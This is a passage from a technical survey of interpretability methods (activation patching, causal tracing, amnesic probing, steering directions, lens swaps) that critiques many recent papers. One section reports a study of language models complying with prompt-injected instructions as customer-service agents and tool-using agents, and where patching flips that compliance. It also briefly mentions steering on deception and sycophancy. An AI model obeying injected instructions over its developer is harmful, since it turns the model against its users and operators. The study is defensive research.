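Patching became widely known through causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model recalls facts. Given the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", the model names the right team in the clean run. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the name, and the model usually no longer gives the right answer. The researcher then restores one hidden state from the clean run at a time and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability returns.

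Two sites stood out. The early site was in the MLPs of the early to middle layers, at the last token of the name, and Meng and colleagues took this to be where the model recalls the fact. The late site was in the upper layers, at the last position of the prompt, and its effect came mainly from attention.

Park and Jo repeated the procedure in 2026 on masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens in any order. This is a useful test of the early site because every position in a diffusion model can attend to the whole prompt. In a decoder-only model, the last token of a name is the first position that can draw on the whole name, so the architecture makes that token a likely place for recall. The early site still appeared at the same token and in the same range of layers in the diffusion models. Removing MLP outputs instead of restoring them gave nearly the same ranking of layers,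 with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 in the two main diffusion models.

The effect was weaker, though. Among the facts that each model was most confident about, restoring the early site recovered at most 86 percent of the lost probability in Llama-3-8B but 31 percent in the diffusion model LLaDA. For Qwen2.5-7B and the diffusion model Dream, which its developers built from Qwen's weights, the figures were 77 and 53 percent. The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts with equal clean probabilities, so lower confidence does not explain it. They conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. (The best layers for editing a fact overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly.)

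Park and Jo call the late site expected, because the model reads its prediction out there. Any transformer would show it.

### Effects built into the method

The logits are computed from the last position's top-layer state, so copying the donor's state there must produce the donor's output exactly, whatever the model has learned. The same patch at the bottom of the stack does nothing if both prompts end in the same token, because the two embeddings are identical. If two such prompts have different answers, the curve for the last position must go from 0 to 1 somewhere between the bottom and the top.

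The opposite holds for the tokens that differ between the prompts. Replacing all of them at the embedding layer is the same as changing the prompt, so the effect starts at its maximum. It falls at later layers, where attention has already copied the information to positions that the patch doesn't cover, and reaches zero at the top layer. If the researcher replaces every position at once, the model predicts the donor's next token whichever layer is patched, because the layers above receive only the donor's states. *Temporal Preference Concepts* calls such patches uninformative and patches a single position instead.

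Gao and Gao deliberately ran a patch of this kind. They swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, then copied the attention keys and values at the label tokens from the swapped prompt into the original at every layer. The patch reproduced the effect of the swap exactly in all three models. In Qwen3-4B, for example, it moved the log-probability gap between the labels by 7.18. They prove that this would happen in any transformer and say it "only checks the harness", meaning that it only tests whether the code works.

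Gao and Gao also patched only the values in nine upper layers of Qwen3-4B, which reproduced 86 percent of the swap's effect. When they instead changed the sentence before a label, the keys in the same nine layers accounted for 2.35 of the total shift of 2.87. Swapping in a different sentence of the same kind moved the gap by only 0.08. The architecture doesn't force these results, so they are evidence about how the model does the task. It seems to use each label token like an entry in a lookup table, with the kind of sentence as the key and the label as the value.

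Patching many positions at once can still be informative if the patch leaves out something that could affect the answer. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), placing trained vectors before the prompt changes a model's verdict on a syllogism. The patch restores hidden states from a run without these vectors but leaves the vectors themselves in place, so they can still influence later layers. In one group of 24 cases with a Gemma model, restoring every prompt token at one layer gave a recovery of 0.786. Restoring only the answer position gave 0.012, and restoring only the syllogism's tokens gave about zero. According to the paper, this does not identify which tokens are responsible, since the full patch also covers the instruction, the label mapping and the answer cue.

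### What an onset locates

Between these extremes, the layer at which a curve rises or falls does depend on the model. Suppose that for the corn prompt the model compares the options at the line break after the last one, in layer 12, and copies the result to the colon in layer 20. If it uses no other route, patching would have these effects, where 1 is a complete change to the donor's answer:

| Site | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
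|---|---|---|---|
| The swapped colour words | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Line break after the last option | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final colon | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Every position | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who patched only the colon would report an onset at layer 20, although the model made the comparison eight layers earlier and at another token. The onset shows when enough information to change the answer has reached the patched position, but the model may have computed that information earlier and elsewhere. Similarly, Wiegreffe and colleagues' result for Olmo 7B shows that the choice of letter has reached the final position by layer 24, but not where the model made that choice.

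Patching several groups of positions better shows where a decision is made. *Represented but misread* (2026) takes its donor states from another version of the same model to find where fine-tuning changed how the model responds to a text. In both model families it tested, the positions after the text carried the difference between the versions from layer 14 onward. In earlier layers, the difference was spread across more positions, including the instruction before the text.

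*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches the tokens of an instruction and, as a useful control, the same number of content tokens that are identical in both prompts. Flips from the control patches would suggest a side effect of patching. The paper locates the onset by fitting a single step to the curve of flips. Such a fit always returns some layer, just as choosing the largest fall in rank always returns a Hard Decision Layer, so the evidence for an onset depends on the size and sharpness of the step.

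The effects of patching different layers also cannot be summed, so a layer's patching effect is not its share of the total change. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing a sentence moved Gao and Gao's measure by 0.23. Patching layers 7 to 13 accounted for 0.15, and patching layers 14 to 20 accounted for another 0.15, which gives a sum of 0.30.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote requests for emails and job applications in two styles, one with more of the hedges and tag questions that linguists have found to be more common among women. The replies to that version were less formal and used simpler language. To find the layers responsible, they patched 1,034 pairs of prompts in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the patched output distribution was from the unpatched one. The divergence was 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to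 7, then fell to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that the early layers contribute most to the effect of style.

The curve does not support this. They do not state which positions they patched, but a patch that covers most of the prompt and misses its end would give a high early plateau and a later decline in any transformer. The plateau would show only that the prompt had changed, and the later decline would occur because information had already moved to the end of the prompt, which the patch misses. KL divergence also measures how much the output changed but not whether it shifted towards the other style, so a garbled output counts as much as a real shift. Garbling is plausible because the two versions often differ a lot in length. Their probes do not single out the early layers either, since accuracy was above 96 percent from layer 1 to layer 28. The finding about the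 replies themselves does not depend on any of this.

### "So" and "yet"

In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) chose prompts that differ in a single word, which makes the results easier to interpret. The model completes sentences such as "Lena studied hard, yet she was ___ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". Changing "yet" to "so" reverses the answer. They patched two positions, the conjunction and the last token of the prompt, on 30 manually checked test examples.

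In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, patching the attention output changed the answer in early to middle layers at the conjunction and in later middle layers at the last token. Patching MLP outputs had little effect at either position. Patching the whole block output at the last token had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer around layer 15. These results suggest that the model computes the contrast near the conjunction and has moved the result to the end of the prompt by about the middle layers.

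Bhattacharyya and Wein also claim that the higher layers only pass the decision on, so swapping their activations cannot reverse the output. The claim about swapping is plausible for attention outputs, since each is a small addition to a stream that already favours one answer. It is also true at the conjunction, whose higher-layer states hardly affect the last token. It cannot be true for the full state at the last token, because at layer 32 the donor's state produces the donor's answer by construction. If their "block output" is the full residual stream, the swap must therefore work at the top layer. That success would not show that the higher layers are passive either, because the patched state passes through them however much computation they do.

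They then used attribution patching to rank the connections between components, and kept the top 1,000. Prompts with and without worked examples shared 51 percent of these connections. For sentences with a negative verb, such as "She breaks rules", the overlap fell to 33.9 percent. So any diagram of how the model reaches "able" or "unable" depends considerably on the prompt format.

### Complying with injected instructions

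In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, hoping the model will follow them instead of its developer's. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, used patching to look for the point at which a model decides to follow such instructions. They gave models the role of a customer service agent for a fictional company and tested them on 300 queries, some with injected instructions and some harmless. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and complied with 28 percent of the attacks.

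A probe could distinguish attacks from harmless queries with at least 80 percent accuracy at every layer. For the patching, Wen and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over runs in which the model resisted. They put this average into runs in which it had complied, let the model write its reply, and counted how often it now resisted. These are the percentages of replies that flipped, for the full state and for each sublayer's output alone:

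| Layer | Full state | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 24 | 90.5 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 28 | 89.3 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| 32 | 85.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 36 | 88.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

In a finer sweep, the rise began at layer 19. Four other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also showed little effect in the first 37 to 44 percent of their layers.

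Wen and colleagues summarise this as a model that knows early and acts late, but the probe detects whether an attack is present, which is easy to read from the words, while the patch tests what affects whether the model complies. A probe trained to separate compliance from resistance would be a fairer comparison. The patch's effect is also low in the early layers partly because it covers only the last token, and the attack is elsewhere in the prompt. Patching the attack's tokens could well have had a large effect there.

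The sublayer columns show that layer 24 does not compute the decision by itself. Swapping either its attention output or its MLP output flips the decision in 21.4 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for swapping the full state, so most of the information that determines the decision comes from earlier layers. Wen and colleagues accept this and call layer 24 a "leverage point" instead of a computation site, which is a more modest claim than their title suggests.

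The last row shows that patching the state at layer 36 flipped 88.1 percent of cases, even though no later layer uses that state and the patch can change only the first token of the reply. It seems that once a reply opens like a refusal, the model usually continues it as one. Much of the effect at layer 24 may work the same way. However, conversations in which the attack came after a harmless first turn provide some evidence that the layer 24 patch does more than change the first token. In those conversations, the patch flipped 87.1 percent of cases at layer 24 and 48.4 percent at layer 36.

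Any large disturbance might knock a model off course, so Wen and colleagues compared the resistant average with other donors. The most careful comparison used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted when they sampled several replies:

| State inserted at layer 24 | Probability of resisting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Resistant average | 0.93 |
| Resistant state with matched content | 0.87 |
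| Compliant average | 0.54 |
| Random vector of matched size | 0.15 |

This rules out the explanation that the patch works only because resisted attacks have different wording. It also suggests that layer 24 does not fully determine the decision. In an ordinary run, the hidden states at the end of a given prompt are the same every time, yet these prompts led to both outcomes. For them, the state at layer 24 determines how likely each outcome is, and the random choice of the first words determines which one occurs. By layers 28 to 32, even patching in the compliant average began to cause resistance, so the effect there depends less specifically on which average is used.

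Results were less consistent on other data. Here, too, the figures are percentages of compliant cases that flipped:

| Attacks | Cases | Layer 24, resistant average | Layer 24, random | Layer 36, resistant average | Layer 36, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two public datasets with varied wording | 90 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 10.0 | – |
| BIPIA, placed in the user's message | 23 | 69.6 | 13.0 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
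| Gandalf | 44 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Hidden in retrieved documents | 150 | 28.7 | – | 43.3 | 43.3 |

On the varied attacks, the patch flipped 11 of 90 cases at layer 24 and 9 of 90 at every tested layer above it. The rise after layer 18 is still visible, but the peak at layer 24 is only two cases higher than the layers above. Wen and colleagues attribute the lower flip rate to the donor, because averaging over varied prompts blurs the contrast between resisting and complying. Donors from the customer service prompts did slightly better, flipping 18.9 percent of cases.

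For attacks hidden in retrieved documents, random vectors matched the resistant average's 43.3 percent at layer 36, so that result is not evidence of anything specific to resistance. The documents covered 300 topics, and differences in topic probably outweighed the difference in behaviour. In a separate pilot with 44 compliant cases, a donor from direct attacks flipped 95.5 percent at layer 24. This suggests the late layers can still redirect the reply, although the pilot used different texts. Random vectors made the model resist far more often here than in the same-prompt test, so researchers need to repeat this control for each dataset and layer.

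Wen and colleagues also trained attack detectors on hidden states and tested them against harmless queries with suspicious vocabulary. The AUROC was 0.888 at layer 1, 0.993 at layer 24 and 0.892 at layer 36. They take this as further confirmation that layer 24 matters for the decision. A detector at layer 16 would be a better test because patching does little there, but they report results only for these three layers.

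The effect nearly disappeared in models that act over many steps. In agents using tools, patching the token where the agent commits to the attacker's action worked no better than patching in a random vector. If a model makes its decision while writing, a single cell cannot hold that decision. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before replying, patching the end of the prompt flipped at most 21 percent of cases.

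### When the answer becomes fixed in written reasoning

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each new token adds a column to the grid, so locating a decision partly means finding when it forms during the reasoning.

For arithmetic, the model seems to work out the answer while writing its reasoning. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", for which the model copies out the equations, works out that B is 5, substitutes it and arrives at 6. They trained a probe for each position and layer of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the values of A and B. Before the reasoning began, the best probes were right 17.9 percent of the time for A and 50.5 percent for B. During the reasoning, both exceeded 97 percent.

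They then patched blocks of the grid, each covering one equation and four layers, with states from a problem that had a different answer. Patching blocks in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, but patching blocks in the original problem rarely did. Patching the most recent equation that stated a needed value had the strongest effect. For instance, when the model was about to write "B = 5", patching its own copy of "B = 2 + 3" changed the result, but patching the same equation in the problem had almost no effect.

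Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is faithful to the computation. Their test holds the text before the target token fixed, so a patch to the problem cannot act by changing the text leading up to that token. The result therefore means that little information bypasses the written steps. Some other model families showed a weak direct link from the problem to the intermediate values.

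A simpler method is to interrupt the model's reasoning and ask for its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence, added the end-of-reasoning marker and recorded the model's answer. On average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 percent of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change.

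Individual tasks differed widely from the average. After Datta and colleagues smoothed out brief flips, the answer never changed in 99 percent of cases where the model had to choose a tool, 67 percent of multiple-choice questions, and only 24 percent of questions with a numeric answer. The low figure for numeric answers agrees with Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic results, although the two papers' titles suggest opposite conclusions. A model can often pick a tool or an option without working anything out, but it usually has to calculate a number.

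An early answer can also be a mistake that the reasoning fails to correct. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes questions whose surface features suggest an answer before the model starts to reason. The reasoning often takes the decisive premise into account, but the model still gives the original answer.

Interrupting the model shows what it would answer if it had to stop, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it continued. It also requires a separate run for every step. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) therefore trains probes to detect from hidden states when the final answer has appeared. The probes are trained on labels from interrupted runs, so they reduce the computation needed but don't provide independent evidence. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks the probabilities of a fixed set of answers and looks for the point where the model's preference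 becomes stable, whether or not the preferred answer is correct.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looks at layers as well as steps. With the logit lens, the answer's probability stayed near chance in early layers and often rose sharply near the top. As a causal check, the study removed the answer token's direction from hidden states at four depths. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases, with a peak in the late layers. Part of that peak probably comes from the method itself, as it does for late patches, because removing the direction that produces a word close to the output lowers the word's score however the model arrived at it.

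## Changing one concept inside a hidden state

Activation patching can show that a hidden state carries a decision, but not which information in the state matters. In the two corn prompts with "yellow" and "grey" swapped, the states at the final colon may differ in the letter the model is about to output, the position of the right option and the colour listed under A. Patching copies the whole state, so if the answer flips from A to B, any of these differences could be responsible.

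A more selective edit changes only one part of the hidden state. The researcher has to decide which part represents the concept, and a wrong choice can still produce the expected result.

### The edits and their formulas

Write h for the hidden state, w for a direction of length 1 and v for a vector of any length:

| Edit | New state |
|---|---|
| Steering | h + αv |
| Projecting out a direction | h − (w·h)w |
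| Patching along a direction | h + (w·h_donor − w·h)w |
| Repeated erasure | P_k … P₂P₁h |
| Swapping two lens coordinates | h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V†h |

For the state (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) used earlier, the projection is 2. Projecting the direction out subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. But if ordinary states have projections between 4 and 6, 0 is not a neutral value, and this edit gives later layers a state unlike any they normally receive. Patching along the direction instead takes the new projection from a real run.

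Comparing steering directions requires a common scale for the strength α, otherwise a longer vector will look better just because it is longer. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that, along that direction, α = 1 moves the average hidden state without the behaviour to the average with it. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at equal side effects, measured as the KL divergence between the model's predictions on neutral sentences with and without steering.

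In repeated erasure, a researcher trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses and trains a new probe on what remains. The researcher repeats this until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. P_i is the projection that removes the i-th probe's directions.

The swap exchanges the amounts of two words in a hidden state. Each word has a lens vector, whose dot product with the state is the word's lens score before normalisation. The matrix V has the two lens vectors as columns. Multiplying the state by the pseudoinverse V† gives c, which contains the amounts of the two words, and σ exchanges the two entries of c. Suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the state is (3.6, 0.8, 5). This state is 3 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector, plus a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Exchanging the 3 and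 the 1 gives (2.8, 2.4, 5), with the remainder unchanged. A dot product with the spider vector would give 3.6 instead of 3 as the amount of "spider", because the two vectors overlap.

### Amnesic probing

Erasure offers a direct way to test whether a model uses what a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT's final hidden states and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any edit, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time:

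| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
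| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm, even though a probe could identify them well. Erasing the coarse part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), but six properties are too few to establish much about the relationship.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, so even random removal ruined the predictions. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the grammatical relation and removing dimensions at random both left 4.7 percent accuracy, so there is little evidence that the relation itself mattered.

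Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. With the word hidden, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while random removal lowered it to 57.3 percent. The effect is still small. In both settings the edit came just before word prediction, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

### How erasure removes the wrong feature

Erasure relies on the probe finding the right directions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use an unrelated feature even when the intended one predicts the label perfectly. In their running example, a researcher wants to erase gender from a model that predicts someone's profession.

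Suppose the hidden state has one coordinate for each, and there are four examples:

| Profession | Gender | Gender label | Profession after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | +1 | −2 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The sign of the gender coordinate gives the correct label in every example. But many probes are trained to maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A probe that uses only gender has a margin of 1, because the first two examples lie at that distance from its boundary. In those two examples, profession happens to agree with gender, so a probe along (0.71, 0.71) raises the margin to 1.41. Training therefore selects a direction that gives profession as much weight as gender.

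Projecting out this direction replaces the profession coordinate with half the difference between profession and gender. A previously perfect classifier that uses only the profession coordinate can then no longer distinguish the first two people. In an amnesic test, this drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier had used gender, even though it had not.

Elazar and colleagues used linear support vector machines, which are probes of this kind. As a second control, they gave the erased label back to the model and retrained the word predictor, and accuracy recovered for most properties. In the example above, this control would miss the problem after one round of erasure, because adding the label to the damaged coordinate restores the profession exactly (0 + 1 = 1, 0 − 1 = −1, −2 + 1 = −1 and 2 − 1 = 1). A second round would erase the whole state, leaving only the label, which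 gives the right profession only half the time. The control would then detect that the erasure had removed too much.

Kumar and colleagues also found on four datasets that erasing a concept destroyed more of the information needed for the main task when the task correlated more strongly with that concept. This matters for amnesic probing because a word's part of speech is closely tied to the word itself, which BERT predicts. Part of the damage from erasing parts of speech could therefore come from losing other information about the word. The finding on phrase boundaries is safer, since removing too much should have hurt accuracy. But it shows only that BERT doesn't need linearly readable information about phrase boundaries, because a nonlinear trace could survive the erasure.

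### Why the best detector can be a poor lever

Even a probe that detects the right concept may give a poor direction for steering. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. For normally distributed classes, the optimal linear probe is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.8)/0.36

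where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. Its direction is (1, −0.8). The classes do not differ on the second coordinate, but the probe uses it to cancel noise in the first, as logistic regression can. The gap between the class means stays at 1, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

The same direction can work poorly for steering. A push of length 1 raises the first coordinate by 0.78 and lowers the second by 0.62. If later layers read the concept from the first coordinate, over a fifth of the effect is lost, and the change to the second coordinate may disturb something else. The push also moves the two coordinates in opposite directions, a combination that is rare in ordinary states.

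However, the geometry does not determine which direction steers better, so this has to be tested by experiment. Later layers might cancel the noise themselves by reading along (1, −0.8), in which case a push along the probe would have more effect than any other push of the same length.

Sadeghi and Becker ran one with a series of directions between the two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

In the example, a λ of 0 gives (1, −0.8), a λ of 1 gives (1, −0.4), and a very large λ gives the mean difference, (1, 0). For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, probes worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per coordinate. Steering worked best when λ was roughly 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction closer to the mean difference.

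Repeating the comparison at ten depths gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the near-best steering directions began at or beyond the near-best probe directions, on the side of the mean difference. Because "at" allows the two sets to meet, this is slightly weaker than finding that the best directions always differ. The 60 tests are also not independent, since neighbouring layers have similar states.

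How well the probe direction steered the model depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did, at equal side effects. For sentiment, it worked about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 percent more effect. But the in-between direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

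Bajwa and Poesio compared the mean difference with logistic regression. For deception and high-stakes requests, logistic regression detected them better and the mean difference steered better. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. They attribute this partly to the data, so it is risky to assume that the mean difference is generally better for steering. They measured whether steering changed the model's perception of a text and whether it changed the model's behaviour, and the two measures sometimes gave different results.

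### When a push has any effect

The same direction can work well in one prompt and badly in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, divide the effect of a small push v on the probability of a concept's words into three factors:

effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

J contains the derivatives of the output logits with respect to the hidden state in this prompt, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the push changes the output, and the last measures whether the change favours the concept.

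The middle factor depends only on the prompt. If the concept's words have a total probability of q, this factor is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only about 0.03 when q is 0.001. The same push therefore has about one-sixteenth of the effect in the second case. In experiments with 50 concepts and four models, steering that kept the text reasonably fluent mostly raised the probability of words that were already likely. About 94.5 percent of the increase went to the top 2.5 percent of the vocabulary.

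This may help explain another result from Sadeghi and Becker, who steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. When a model's wrong answer varied from sample to sample, steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction with the same side effect. When the model repeated the same wrong answer, steering raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points. "I don't know" was probably closer to being the model's answer on the questions where its answers varied, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

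Shafran and Geva also found that the output responds strongly to only a few dozen directions at a time, out of several thousand, and that these directions change with the prompt. Mean differences had 26.4 percent more influence on the output than linear probes of equal length. Restricting probes to the influential directions during training improved median steering performance by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, but reduced detection accuracy by 3 percent. It therefore seems possible for one direction to work fairly well for both detection and steering, but training a probe for detection alone does not reliably find it.

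### Swapping a spider for an ant

The most specific tests so far replace an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the lens coordinates of "spider" and "ant" at every token changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

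The model answered as if the animal were an ant but never said "ant", so a simple push towards that word would not explain the result. In another example, the model completed a rhyming couplet with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" before the model wrote the line produced "the morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, which suggests the model had planned the ending.

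For 50 factual prompts with an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues replaced that step with a random concept from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the most likely output in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining cases, the lens vectors may have only partly captured the model's representation of the step.

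They also tested whether one representation of a concept could serve several tasks. If it could, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" should change the capital, language or continent the model gives, depending on the prompt. Across 16 tasks involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best on countries and badly on number words, for which the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector.

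In Sonnet 4.5, swapping "spider" for "ant", and other swaps like it, took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to find the answer. If the swap worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" some of the vector for "6", swapping the animal and swapping the answer should work in the same layers.

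This is good evidence that the vectors do not simply overlap. It also counts against the idea that, for example, a country and its capital share one general direction that either swap would change. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap worked, so it does not show what happened in the others.

### The part of a concept that does the work

A lens vector may be only a small part of a concept's full representation. To test its importance, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate direction for each intermediate step by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the step in different ways, then subtracting the average for all steps. They split each direction into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination of lens vectors accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's squared length.

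These are the results of swapping each part on 90 prompts:

| Swap | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| Lens part of the separate direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows a test of how the remainder has its effect. A change to the remainder could lead later layers to write the new concept back into the lens part. Holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run removed most of the remainder's effect, so its influence seems to pass through the lens part.

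The lens part's greater effect for its size is less surprising, since the lens comes from derivatives that measure effects on the output. But those derivatives were averaged over unrelated texts and not fitted to these questions, so they did not guarantee that changing "spider" would change the number of legs in the model's answer.

A further experiment shows that even a concept with a causal role in one task may have none in another. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question:

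| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whether or not the swap changed the answer. A word's presence in the lens therefore does not show that the model uses it for the task.

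Gurnee and colleagues describe the last two tasks as automatic processing that bypasses the lens vectors. But the swap covered only the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when continuing it. A second experiment edited every position. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke lines when continuing the text, but the lens showed almost no counts during that task, so there was little to swap. Both experiments support the claim, but neither is conclusive alone.

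### Vectors that steer without being readable

A direction can also influence a model even if a lens doesn't reveal it. For example, a function vector represents a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Researchers make one by averaging the last token's hidden state over prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average for prompts without them. Adding this vector to a hidden state in a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

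In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks in each of six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering produced the right answer more than 10 percent of the time, while the lens ranked that answer among the top ten words less than 10 percent of the time at every layer. The reverse happened in three combinations. Nadaf calls the pattern "universal" in the abstract and says steering always does at least as well as the lens, but those three combinations contradict this.

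The function vectors gave incoherent word lists, even when steering was over 90 percent accurate. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. This suggests that the vectors specify a computation instead of pushing the model towards particular words.

The 10 unreadable cases are weaker evidence that the information is hidden. Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering, in which the model may not have computed the answer. For most tasks, steering also counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to find it at one position. A nonlinear probe could read the answer in five of the 10 cases. A version of the tuned lens helped little, but it could only rescale and shift each coordinate, not rotate or mix them. Nadaf did not test the Jacobian lens.

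Function vectors show that a direction can influence the model even when its lens list is blank or confusing. But successful steering shows only that the model can respond to a direction, and the model may not use that direction in ordinary runs.

### Opening a dormant pathway

Patching along a direction was meant to be safer than steering, because it uses values from a real run. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that it can still create an effect the model does not normally have. They give a network that copies its input x in two steps:

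x → (x, 0, x), then output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third coordinate carries x to the output. The first varies with x but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant coordinates. Suppose we patch along it when the current input is 1 and the donor's is 5, with states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The donor's projection is larger by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output even though the third coordinate hasn't changed. This happens because the difference between the two states in the first coordinate leads the patch to activate the second.

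Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a drink. They optimised single directions so that patching them would switch the model from the right name to the wrong one. One direction was in the MLP activations of layer 8, where earlier work had found little contribution to this task, and the other was in the residual stream:

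| Patch at layer 8 | Logit gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

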